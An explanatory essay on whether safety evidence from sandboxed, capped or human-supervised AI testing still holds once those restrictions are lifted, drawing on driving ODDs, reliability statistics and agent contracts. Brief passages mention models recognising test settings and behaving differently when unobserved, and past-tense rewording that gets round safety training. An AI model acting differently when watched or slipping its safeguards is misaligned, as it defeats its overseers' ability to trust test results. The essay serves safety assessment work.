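# Whether safety evidence from restricted testing still holds when the restrictions are lifted

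## What a test restriction does, and why lifting it matters

Developers usually test a new AI system under limits. They keep a driverless car to a few mapped streets, run a program on an isolated computer, cap its spending, or have a person beside it who can step in. A restriction is any such limit on testing that someone may later lift. Safety evidence is any observation offered to support the claim that a system is unlikely to cause harm, and for a new system much of it comes from restricted tests. Eventually the developer wants to lift the restrictions and must decide how much weight to give the earlier results.

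Suppose a company tests a software agent, an AI model that can run commands and operate other programs with little human help, on 5,000 maintenance tasks. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the company's computer systems with no internet connection. It can spend at most $20 on each task, and an employee must approve each action before it runs. The agent finishes the tasks and nothing goes wrong. The company then connects it to the live systems, removes the spending cap and stops requiring approval. The model is unchanged, but the test result came from the model, the sandbox, the cap and the employee working together, and the last three are now gone.

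Dropping the human approver is already common. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before many actions. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions were starting in a mode that skips those checks altogether. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans so that an automated classifier reviews each action in the user's place. This replaces one restriction with another, so it is a milder step than the one in the example, but it raises the same problem.

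### What a test has to establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats safety evaluation as an inference from what a system did in a test to what it will do under conditions the test did not include. This inference needs a sample large enough to tell a real difference from noise, and test inputs that represent the inputs of actual use. A pass also has to reflect a lasting property of the system rather than its having learned to pass. Running another 5,000 tasks in the same sandbox enlarges the sample but does not make the sandbox more like the live systems.

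The company hopes its safety evidence will transfer, meaning that evidence from one set of conditions will support a safety claim about another. An operating envelope is the full range of conditions in which testers ran the system (the tested envelope) or in which its operators allow it to run (the permitted envelope). When the company lifts its three limits, the permitted envelope grows immediately while the tested envelope stays the same.

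Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", whether or not it displays that capability on a particular occasion. An agent that never deletes a database during testing may have lacked the permission, the skill or any tendency to do so. Lifting the restrictions grants the permission, but the test may have provided very little evidence about the agent's skill or tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that many propensity tests confuse tendency with ability when their situations vary in difficulty, and that many ask a model hypothetical questions where the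 answer has no real consequences.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated environment. In its example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers limit the force it can use on contact. When the same robot works in a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable its autonomy before they start work. A safety case for one setting is therefore little evidence that the robot is safe in the other. Makers of automated vehicles specify the environment as an operational design domain, the operating conditions the vehicle is specifically designed for.

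General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, so a safety case has no single environment to name. McDermid and colleagues observe that developers mostly evaluate the model itself and pay less attention to where people will use it. Their example of a flat electric motor for cars, a much simpler product with fewer possible uses than a language model, suggests why this could cause trouble. The motor might sit at every wheel, on the rear axle alone, or on the rear axle with one more at each front wheel. Analysing it for all of these uses is harder than analysing one actual car.

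### Four things a restriction can do

A restriction can limit which situations arise in testing, as a geofence (a digital boundary that a vehicle may not cross) or a list of approved users does. Once the restriction is lifted, the system meets situations that were not tested, and meets familiar ones more or less often than before. The new situations may look ordinary. Bengio and colleagues note that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training, and a small group of approved users might never write that way. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that for a propensity such as safety, a few strong deviations may change the overall picture greatly, so a broad claim needs evidence from a large variety of situations. A good average result on the approved users' requests is weak support for such a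 claim.

A restriction can also limit what the system is able to do, by withholding tools, money or running time. Removing it can turn a harmless mistake into a damaging one. It can also reveal that the system never took some action in testing because it couldn't, when the testers had thought it was holding back. Testers can easily make this error when they cap tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that if a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, and a tight token budget stops the agent early, then the test has failed to measure that capacity. The low score is partly a result of the budget, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

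Safety drivers and human approvers catch errors before they cause harm, but the system still makes them. The number of harms during testing can therefore be far lower than the number of errors that would have caused harm without supervision.

Finally, a restriction can reveal to the system that it is being tested. Invented customer names, a notice of the remaining budget or a request for approval at every step can all make a setting look artificial. When these cues are removed, the system may behave differently even though its task and tools are unchanged. This worry used to be fairly speculative, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

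Most real restrictions do several of these jobs, including some nobody intended. The sandbox in the example keeps real customers out (selection), blocks the internet (limitation), confines any damage to a copy (catching) and may be recognizable as a sandbox (information). The spending cap limits the agent and also stops a runaway process before the bill grows. The employee catches errors but, less obviously, also affects which situations the agent reaches. Each time the employee rejects a bad step, the agent continues from a cleaner state than it would have reached alone, so the testers never see what it does after several uncorrected mistakes.

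Restoring realism therefore takes more than opening the network connection. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that tests agents in simulated environments, acknowledges that its simulations cannot fully reproduce ambiguous surroundings, unreliable tools, or the conflict between finishing a task and respecting a safety rule. It proposes adding realism in stages. Testers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then move selected scenarios to sandboxed copies of real applications. The last stage would be limited, monitored work in real settings, with a human still approving any consequential action.

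### A supervised test measures the pair

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) examines the supervisor's role in testing self-driving cars on public roads, where a safety driver sits ready to take the wheel. It treats the driver and the car as one "combined human-autonomy system". The failure rate that an observer sees includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the human fails to rescue it.

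The same arithmetic applies to the software agent. Suppose that it makes a dangerous error on a fraction *a* of its tasks and that the employee misses a fraction *m* of those errors. Harm then occurs on a fraction

*h* = *a* × *m*

of tasks. Testers who count only harms learn *h*, which belongs to the agent and the employee together. When the employee leaves, *m* becomes 1 and the harm rate becomes *a*, which is 1/*m* times higher. Say the test produced one harm per 10,000 tasks. If the employee was missing one error in ten, the agent was making one per 1,000 tasks, and harm will now be ten times as frequent. If the employee was missing nine in ten, the agent was making about one per 9,000, and harm will rise by only a ninth. Nothing in the figure of one per 10,000 separates these two cases.

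Anthropic measured *m* in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. By the formula, removing a reviewer like the average tester would raise harm from such commands by about 16%, while removing the classifier would raise it about ninefold. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

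The company published these numbers to explain a change to its own product, which is a reason for caution. The 13.6% also comes from a restricted test. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and they worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose. A developer guarding a live database may well check more carefully, so it is unclear whether the result transfers to ordinary work. Evidence from ordinary use is mixed. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes.

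A more vigilant supervisor makes a test safer but makes the record of harms less informative about the system alone. Testers can get around this by counting interventions as well as harms. The errors the supervisor stops come to *a* × (1 − *m*) and the errors that slip through come to *a* × *m*, which add up to *a*. This works only if someone checks which of the rejected actions would have done damage, since supervisors also reject harmless ones.

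The calculation also applies only to the version that the testers observed. Koopman and Osyk stress that human performance changes with the machine's failure rate, and that it becomes harder for a supervisor to assure safety as the automation matures. A catch rate measured on an early, error-prone agent will therefore tend to overstate how well supervisors catch the errors of a later one. The calculation also assumes that the agent errs equally often whether or not someone is watching. There is some reason to doubt this, because a restriction may itself indicate to the agent that it is being watched.

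Medical device regulators accept the human-AI team as the proper thing to test. One principle in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) is to assess the performance of the team "rather than just the device in isolation". A score for a radiologist working with software is the right basis for approving the two together, but a poor basis for letting the software read scans alone. Kaur extends the point beyond supervisors, noting that a measured rate of harm depends on the model and on four features of the test, which are the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the way of sampling. Changing any of these four changes the measured rate even though the model stays the same.

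### What remains of an earlier result

After a restriction is lifted, an earlier result may still hold, hold in part, or be irrelevant to the new conditions. Which of these applies depends on the claim the result is supposed to support, so the company's 5,000 tasks can still support one claim, partly support another, and be irrelevant to a third.

The claim that the agent can do maintenance work of this kind probably still holds. More money and wider access do not take an ability away, although live systems may be messier than the copy. If no task in the test cost more than $3, the agent never reached the $20 cap, and lifting it gives little reason to doubt the results on similar tasks. There would be more reason for doubt if the agent could read the cap in its instructions and was spending less because of it.

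The claim that the agent does its work safely may hold only in part. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that agents' ability to carry out tasks often extends to tasks they have not seen before, but their ability to do so safely frequently does not. Its explanation is that the link between a task and its safe execution can be inherently more complex than the link between the task and its execution alone. If that is right, an agent's success at new tasks is weak evidence that it does them safely. Bengio and colleagues cite similar evidence that language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

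The test provides no evidence about some claims. No company data reached the internet during the 5,000 tasks, but the sandbox had no connection, so no agent could have leaked any. Kaur gives the general rule that if a procedure draws out harm equally often from safe and unsafe models, finding no harm is not evidence that a model is safe. A log of attempted connections would be better evidence, since a careless agent might have tried to connect and a careful one would not.

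## How the operational design domain works, and attempts to extend it to general-purpose AI

Makers of driverless cars have a standard way to state which conditions a safety claim covers. J3016, the document in which the standards body SAE International sets out the levels of driving automation, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These can include, among other things, limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. An ODD for a driverless taxi might allow city streets within a mapped area, speeds up to 60 km/h, the hours from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and dry weather or light rain.

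The maker usually writes the ODD early in development, so it describes the conditions the system is intended to handle, and testing may cover only some of them. For example, a maker can design a car for speeds up to 60 km/h but never test it above 50 km/h.

An ODD has to specify how conditions interact as well as the range allowed for each. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates an ODD's taxonomy (the parameters and their allowed ranges) from its ontology (how the parameters constrain one another). The taxi might cope with 60 km/h and with light rain, but not with both together. Experts can often state the ranges, but interactions that depend on something as complex as weather are much harder to write down in advance, so hand-written domains are often incomplete. Christensen and colleagues propose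 building the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded set of conditions becomes an anchor point, and a new set counts as inside the domain if it lies close enough to the anchors. This can capture interactions that nobody thought to write down, but the resulting domain covers little beyond the recorded conditions.

The car also has to detect when it is leaving the ODD. Satellite positioning makes this fairly easy for a geofence, but detecting "light rain" requires a sensor and a threshold. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that software that flags unusual inputs is not enough, because it compares them with the training data and not with the ODD. If a car was trained on thousands of hours of snow footage, the software may not flag snow even though the car's safety case excludes it.

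At Level 3 of J3016, a car that leaves its operational design domain prompts a person to take over. At Level 4, it must reach a minimal risk condition without help, typically by stopping somewhere safe. At both levels, the car has to keep working for a while outside its domain, since heavy rain, for example, may begin well before a person takes over or the car finds a place to stop.

A safety case therefore covers only operation within the declared domain and departures from it. The template that McDermid and colleagues reproduce has one branch for operation inside the defined context and another for whether the system stays safe enough outside it. If the taxi company wants to run until midnight, it has to extend the ODD and support a new claim. Because the domain is written down, it is obvious that the two extra hours need support. But the ODD doesn't determine how far the record up to 10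 p.m. counts towards them, which is a statistical question.

### Why the domain needs frequencies

A system can stay inside its domain and still fail much more often than it did in testing. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains this with a program that tells dogs from cats. The program recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the proportions and measures 86%. Neither tester made a mistake, and every picture belonged to the domain. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be

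3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% ≈ 90.7%.

The weights in this sum are the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Lifting a restriction can change the profile without adding any new kind of situation. Suppose a coding agent makes a dangerous error on 0.1% of software updates and 1% of database changes. Its approved test users ask for database changes 5% of the time and software updates the rest of the time, so the overall rate is about 1.5 errors per 1,000 tasks. The company then opens the agent to all its staff, and database changes rise to 40% of requests. The overall rate rises to 4.6 per 1,000, about three times as high, even though the testers covered both kinds of task and the error rate for each is unchanged.

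Wiesbrock proposes dividing the domain into classes of situation, assigning a probability to each class, and drawing test cases in those proportions. If dogs should appear in 3/7 of the test pictures and a third of German dogs are black, then one in seven pictures should show a black dog. The tester keeps splitting classes until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model of the frequencies is better than none.

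A representative sample seems right for estimating an average, but it is less helpful for rare disasters, because a situation that arises once in 100,000 trips will usually be missing from a sample of 10,000. Choosing one also requires the maker to predict how the product will be used, which is hard when users are still working that out. A maker who can't predict this can at least report accuracy on the worst class. Whatever the mix of animals, the program's accuracy should not fall below the 85% it scored on dogs, provided that the dogs it has to classify are like those in the test.

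### Giving a general model an envelope

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already applies the ODD to any AI-based system in its field, according to Christensen and colleagues. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending it to general-purpose models. Khlaaf works in system safety engineering, where a risk combines the severity of a hazard with its probability. Both depend on where people use the system, as with the robot in the care home and the factory. Khlaaf argues that without a defined envelope, a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk.

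Khlaaf argues that a developer who wants to deploy a model in several fields should carry out a risk assessment for each intended use, instead of trying to assess the model for everything. The analogy is to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

Each assessment covers five categories. The first is the application, such as law, finance or human health. The second is the people involved, including those whose data the system uses and any human in the loop. The assessor has to specify that human's role, such as correcting errors or bearing accountability. The third is the vector, the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the model or the interface. The fourth is protected characteristics, including age, race, disability and language. The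 fifth is the organization's assets, including money, data and computing power.

One of Khlaaf's worked examples is a program that classifies skin cancers. The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups of people, and the triggering event is someone using the program on non-white skin. The assessor enters human health as the application, the end user as the person involved, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic. The potential effect is that the program misses a cancer or labels it benign. Khlaaf rates this risk 2B, which means critical severity and probable occurrence. The assessor then records mitigations and rates the risk again, repeating both steps until no undesirable risk remains.

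This is a useful way to find hazards, but unlike the taxi's ODD, it does not set conditions that the system can monitor, such as "no heavy rain". In Khlaaf's scheme, "race" is a prompt for the assessor, and somebody still has to turn the finding into a limit or a repair. The developer of the skin program could collect more images or restrict the program to the skin tones that its data cover, but the restriction would protect some patients from misdiagnosis by denying them the service. Khlaaf also leaves estimating probabilities to future work, so the scheme does not supply an operational profile.

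McDermid and colleagues call Khlaaf's kind of assessment "downstream" safety because it starts from a product in its context of use. Most safety work on frontier models is "upstream". It uses capability tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour to assess what a model can do in general, such as whether it could evade human control or help someone make a weapon.

Car makers have some experience with upstream assessment. Their standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a "safety element out of context", a component whose final vehicle they do not yet know, such as the electric motor that McDermid and colleagues found awkward to analyse. Upstream and downstream testers work to very different standards. Attempts to break a model's safeguards may succeed tens of percent of the time, whereas downstream engineers may require fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations. McDermid and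 colleagues argue that whether this gap is disqualifying depends on the context of use.

McDermid and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, though they present this as a research proposal rather than a working method. Upstream testers would identify general ways in which models go wrong, such as failing when inputs differ from the training data. Downstream engineers would then work out what each could mean for a particular product. If a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, for example, they would ask whether the road signs have the same meanings and are the same size, since the car might not detect smaller signs from far enough away.

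The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet certain obligations under the AI Act. It applies to models, not to the systems that others build from them, but its signatories agree that their evaluations will have external validity and will at least match the model's expected use context, for instance with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model take actions). They must consider any integrations they plan for the model, as well as those people already use for similar models, if they know of them and cannot rule out that their own model will be used similarly.

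The Code comes close to addressing the removal of restrictions. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by changes in user access, in computing power at the time of use, or in what the model can act on. This would catch many of the changes that matter. But the requirement to match expected use is one of the rules for drawing out a model's abilities, and it gives scaffolding and tool access as examples without mentioning the mix of tasks. A provider could therefore test with the right tools and still have the wrong operational profile.

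### Envelopes for agents

An envelope for an agent has to cover its actions as well as its surroundings. The envelope in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes the actions an agent may take, the subject areas it may reason about, the properties that must always hold and the regulations that apply. A certificate then ties the evidence to one version of the agent.

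Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, develop a similar idea for banks in a working draft. Their profile states that an agent works reliably within a boundary

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*),

where *T* is how much the agent does on its own, *O* is its ODD, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* is the set of controls that contain it. Each part implies a test that the agent could fail. The claim about autonomy fails if the logs show people approving requests by reflex, and the claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow more than *A*⁺. The claim about the domain fails if the agent carries on after leaving it. If the agent operates outside any part of the boundary, the whole claim lapses. New tools, wider credentials, weaker controls or a model update can also void or narrow it.

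Under this scheme, the old profile no longer applies once the maintenance agent moves from a sandbox to live systems with no spending cap and no human approver. The move changes the domain, removing the approver changes both the autonomy and the controls, and removing the cap also changes the controls. Hsu and colleagues want a profile system to distinguish changes that void a profile from those that need partial retesting and those that don't affect the claim. Sorting a change into one of these groups requires judging whether the earlier evidence transfers. The profile makes that judgment visible but does not supply the evidence for it.

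Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, put the limited scope into the mathematics. Their contract has preconditions, hard limits on matters such as tool use and spending, and softer limits from which an agent may recover. For the hard limits, the agent satisfies the contract if

P(no hard violation at any step | the preconditions hold at the start) ≥ *p*.

The probability *p* is conditional on the preconditions, so a high value gives no assurance about a session that begins without meeting them.

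Even inside the scope, the guarantee can be weaker than it looks. Engineers commonly certify a chain of agents by multiplying the agents' reliabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. An operator who uses a second copy of a model to watch for departures from the envelope may therefore get little extra protection. The researchers also calculated a guaranteed minimum reliability without assuming independence. Their best bound for one four-stage chain was about 41%, which is valid but too low to reassure most customers.

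Bensalem and colleagues divide the checks into three layers, each of which relies on the guarantee of the one before. Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies before the robot senses its surroundings. The operational layer then compares the estimated state of the world with the ODD. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lets the robot take a dim corridor to Room 12 at limited speed. The functional layer monitors movement and force while the robot works. Their ODD covers physical layout, sensor visibility and time of day, as a driving ODD might, and also rules about authority and social restrictions such as privacy.

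If the three layers meet their guarantees with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then the probability that all three hold is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2,

or zero if that sum is negative. With 99% for each layer, the minimum is 97%. This does not require the layers to fail independently, but it does require good estimates of all three numbers. Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody can yet produce these reliably for language-model agents, because each step depends on the previous ones and the same instruction can lead to different plans. Replacing the model means estimating them again.

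An ordinary contract of this type guarantees nothing if any of its assumptions is breached. Bensalem and colleagues also describe a "robust contract", in which a small breach would weaken the guarantee by no more than a proportional amount. A company could then calculate how much assurance it would lose by moving slightly outside the tested conditions. To do this, it would need to measure how far it had moved. Engineers can measure distances between speeds or temperatures, but Bensalem and colleagues know of no adequate measure for the meanings that language models handle.

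Military testers face an even less orderly environment. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that the record does not support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave. They think testing could support narrower claims if the methods mature. For example, a claim could be limited to a bounded mission envelope, which restricts trust in the agent to a particular role, such as planning or advising, in a stated context. Testers cannot list every situation an agent might meet, but they can sample from a declared range of conditions and report how much of it they covered. Richard and colleagues see two limits to borrowing this idea from automated driving. The conditions of a conflict are harder to state in advance than weather, road types and speeds, and an adversary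 may deliberately push the agent into situations its makers left out.

### Objections to the borrowed idea

The lack of a map is a problem for civilian systems too. A geofence works because every location has coordinates. Christensen and colleagues' method likewise needs conditions expressed as numbers. It is unclear what numbers would place a request for spreadsheet help inside a domain and a subtly dangerous request outside it, since two requests can share most of their words but ask for completely different things.

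The best reply is to limit the system's actions and leave the language it can be given unrestricted. Hsu and colleagues do this for platforms on which bank staff build their own agents. They describe the domain of such a platform as "open by construction", and give the example of a system at the payments company Stripe that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. The platform's owner states a limit on what any session can do, instead of predicting the requests. Software blocks every class of action outside that limit, so the limit does not depend on the agent obeying a policy. The owner's claim is refuted if even one session exceeds the limit.

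This reply is convincing for harms that require a forbidden action, such as sending customer data to an outside address. It is much less convincing for harms caused by permitted actions, because an agent allowed to edit code can introduce a security flaw without exceeding its permissions. Hsu and colleagues accept this limit, noting that the platform's profile covers only containment, not the quality of an agent's work.

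Another objection is that a model's maker cannot declare its domain, because users decide what to do with it. Khlaaf's reply is to assess each use, and Hsu and colleagues similarly attach their profile to a deployment, not to a product. An agent with read-only access to a sandbox would then be assessed separately from the same agent with live credentials. This works well for a bank or a hospital, which can choose a use and control access, but poorly when members of the public bring their own tasks directly to a general model, as McDermid and colleagues note they often do. In that case no downstream engineer limits the use, and the domain may be defined only by a paragraph in the terms of service.

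Even the agent may not receive the written limits on its use. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of instruction files that agents load for research tasks. The library's public overview places whole areas of medical decision-making out of scope, but agents load the instruction files, not the overview. The paper reports a check of the 163 instruction files, which confirmed an explicit limit on scope in only 10.

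Dangerous capabilities raise an objection that is harder to answer. If a model can give substantial help with a biological weapon, it makes little difference that its maker declared it suitable only for customer service. McDermid and colleagues compare such capabilities to what engineers call particular risks, such as an aircraft engine bursting and cutting the power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. They still argue that context decides whether a capability is harmful, since a model that can acquire more computing power might use that power to search for signs of cancer. That is true of many capabilities, but the relevant context for this one includes people who want weapons, whatever application the maker chooses.

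The EU Code deals with this by requiring signatories' tests to match both expected use and the ability of the relevant malicious actors to draw out what the model can do. The test conditions then depend on the attacker's resources, whatever use the maker intended. So an ODD can organize evidence about accidents in a given use, but it is the wrong tool for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because someone who steals the model can run it without any of the maker's limits.

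### A sample domain for a coding agent

Coding agents are a good test of how well these ideas work in practice. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classifies command-line agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose, because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet for a wide range of tasks. Even so, a company might write the following operational design domain for one.

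| Condition | Limit | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One model version and a fixed list of tools | Enforce it by refusing to start if anything differs |
| Code | Three internal repositories, on a separate branch | Enforce it by issuing no other credentials |
| Network | The company's own package server | Enforce it by blocking other connections |
| Budget | $20 and two hours per task | Enforce it by ending the run |
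| Actions | Edit files, run tests and propose changes, but not merge or deploy them | Enforce it by withholding permissions |
| Requester | An engineer who knows the code | Check the login, but not the knowledge |
| Task | Routine maintenance that does not alter security-critical logic | Lock known sensitive files and estimate the rest with a classifier |
| Instructions | Obey the requester, not text found in files | Track the source of text, but not guarantee how the model treats it |
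| Task mix | At most 10% database work | Count tasks, if their labels are correct |
| Review | An engineer understands each change before merging it | Require an approval, but not attention |

Software can enforce the limits on configuration, code, network, budget and actions if someone sets them up correctly. The tests an agent is allowed to run can include programs it wrote itself, so the network and credential limits must apply to those programs too. Software cannot enforce the other limits, which concern meaning, knowledge, attention or frequency. It can supply evidence about them, but ultimately the company is declaring that they hold.

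A fixed list of permissions is also imprecise, because different tasks need different access. Upgrading a software package requires access to the package server, while correcting a spelling mistake does not. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes giving an agent short-lived permissions for its current task. A language model drafts them from the user's request and other sources, and a conventional program checks them before any action takes effect. This should bring what the agent can do closer to what it needs to do. Software would also enforce part of the declared limit on tasks, although the drafting model can still misread the request.

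To relax an enforced limit, such as the budget or the ban on deployment, an engineer has to change a setting, which creates an obvious occasion to review the evidence. But the agent can move outside a declared limit, and so leave its domain, without anyone changing a setting. This happens if it becomes popular with staff who don't know the code, or if reviewers start approving changes without reading them. The company will find out only if it is tracking who uses the agent and whether reviewers read the changes.

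Developers need to design separately how a system exits its domain. A car that has stopped on the hard shoulder is usually fairly safe, but an agent that stops halfway through restructuring a live database can leave it unusable. Within the sample domain, stopping halfway does little harm because it leaves only an unfinished branch that an engineer can delete. Once the company allows the agent to deploy its changes, stopping safely requires a way to reverse them. Even a thousand harmless interruptions in the sandbox provide almost no evidence that the reversal will work.

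## What failure-free operation under one set of conditions proves about another

The taxi company that wants to extend its hours has much the same problem as engineers who assess nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor in an emergency. The engineers can test a system on thousands of simulated incidents, but a real plant may produce a different mix. Their methods start from the simplest case, in which nothing changes between the test and later use.

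### The zero-failure rule

Let *q* be the failure probability per demand, meaning the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn task or situation. If demands are independent, the chance that a system passes *N* of them in a row is (1 − *q*)^*N*. An assessor who wants confidence 1 − α looks for the largest *q* at which such a run would still happen with probability α:

(1 − *q*)^*N* = α, which gives *q* ≈ ln(1/α)/*N*.

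For 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so 4,600 demands without a failure support a failure probability of at most one in 1,000. For 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, so 3,000 demands are enough. Confidence here means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, a failure-free run this long would occur at most 1% (or 5%) of the time. It doesn't mean that the system has a 99% (or 95%) chance of being safe.

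The rule requires more clean runs as the target gets stricter. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion by sampling alone takes three billion clean runs, even at 95% confidence.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists five assumptions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to the rule. Test cases must occur in the same proportions as demands in use. The tests must be independent, some mechanism must detect any failure, there must be more than 100 tests, and none may fail. Reactor protection systems meet the last four fairly easily. The system resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. Failures are easy to detect because the correct response to a simulated incident is nearly always to shut the reactor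 down. If a test fails, engineers correct the software and start counting again from zero.

These assumptions are harder to meet for AI systems. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested language models that read a chemical's official hazard statements from a web page. The best model passed all 90 runs, which covered nine chemicals ten times each. The upper end of the researchers' estimate of its failure probability was 3.6% when they treated the runs as 90 separate tests, but 33.5% when they counted each chemical once. Repeating a task shows whether a model is consistent on that task, but gives little evidence of how it will perform on a new one.

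The mix of cases in the tests may also differ from the mix in real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults and favours hard or suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which imitates use. Many AI benchmarks are closer to debug testing, so testers have to reweight the results by the operational profile before using them to estimate reliability. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each showed up about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2.

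Researchers have found ways to relax the requirement that nothing fails. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) lets testers continue after a failure and stop once they can put a low enough bound on the chance that the next input will cause an unsafe failure of a kind they have not yet seen. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs, so it still depends on the first assumption, that test and use share one operational profile.

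### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them for

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. By the end of 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver.

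The 275 million figure is the most favourable case because it assumes no deaths. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that they are 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Less serious events are much easier to study, since human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A company could show that its cars match that rate with 1.6 million crash-free miles, which the same fleet could drive in a month.

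Kalra and Paddock used national death rates because they were considering cars that can drive wherever a person can. The test miles would therefore have to resemble national driving, including motorways, snow and rural roads at night. A company that drove 275 million miles in a few sunny suburbs would have covered the required distance, but not under the conditions the calculation assumes.

### When the mix of situations changes

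Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives a possible example of reliability falling when the way a system is used changes. A commercial teleswitch (a remotely operated switch) suddenly became less reliable after about a tenth of a year of use. Bishop suggests that the move from field trials to full operation may have been the cause, though the data cannot confirm it.

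Bishop and Povyakalo's later paper calculates how much a clean test record is worth after such a change. They divide demands into classes, such as different types of reactor incident. Class *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of use and received *n*ᵢ tests, all of which the system passed. Its failure probability *q*ᵢ is unknown. The failure probability in use is the weighted sum

*Q* = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

The chance that every test passes is the product of the terms (1 − *q*ᵢ)^*n*ᵢ, which is never greater than exp(−Σ *n*ᵢ*q*ᵢ). An assessor can reject any combination of failure probabilities that makes this chance smaller than α. All the combinations that remain satisfy

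Σ *n*ᵢ*q*ᵢ ≤ ln(1/α).

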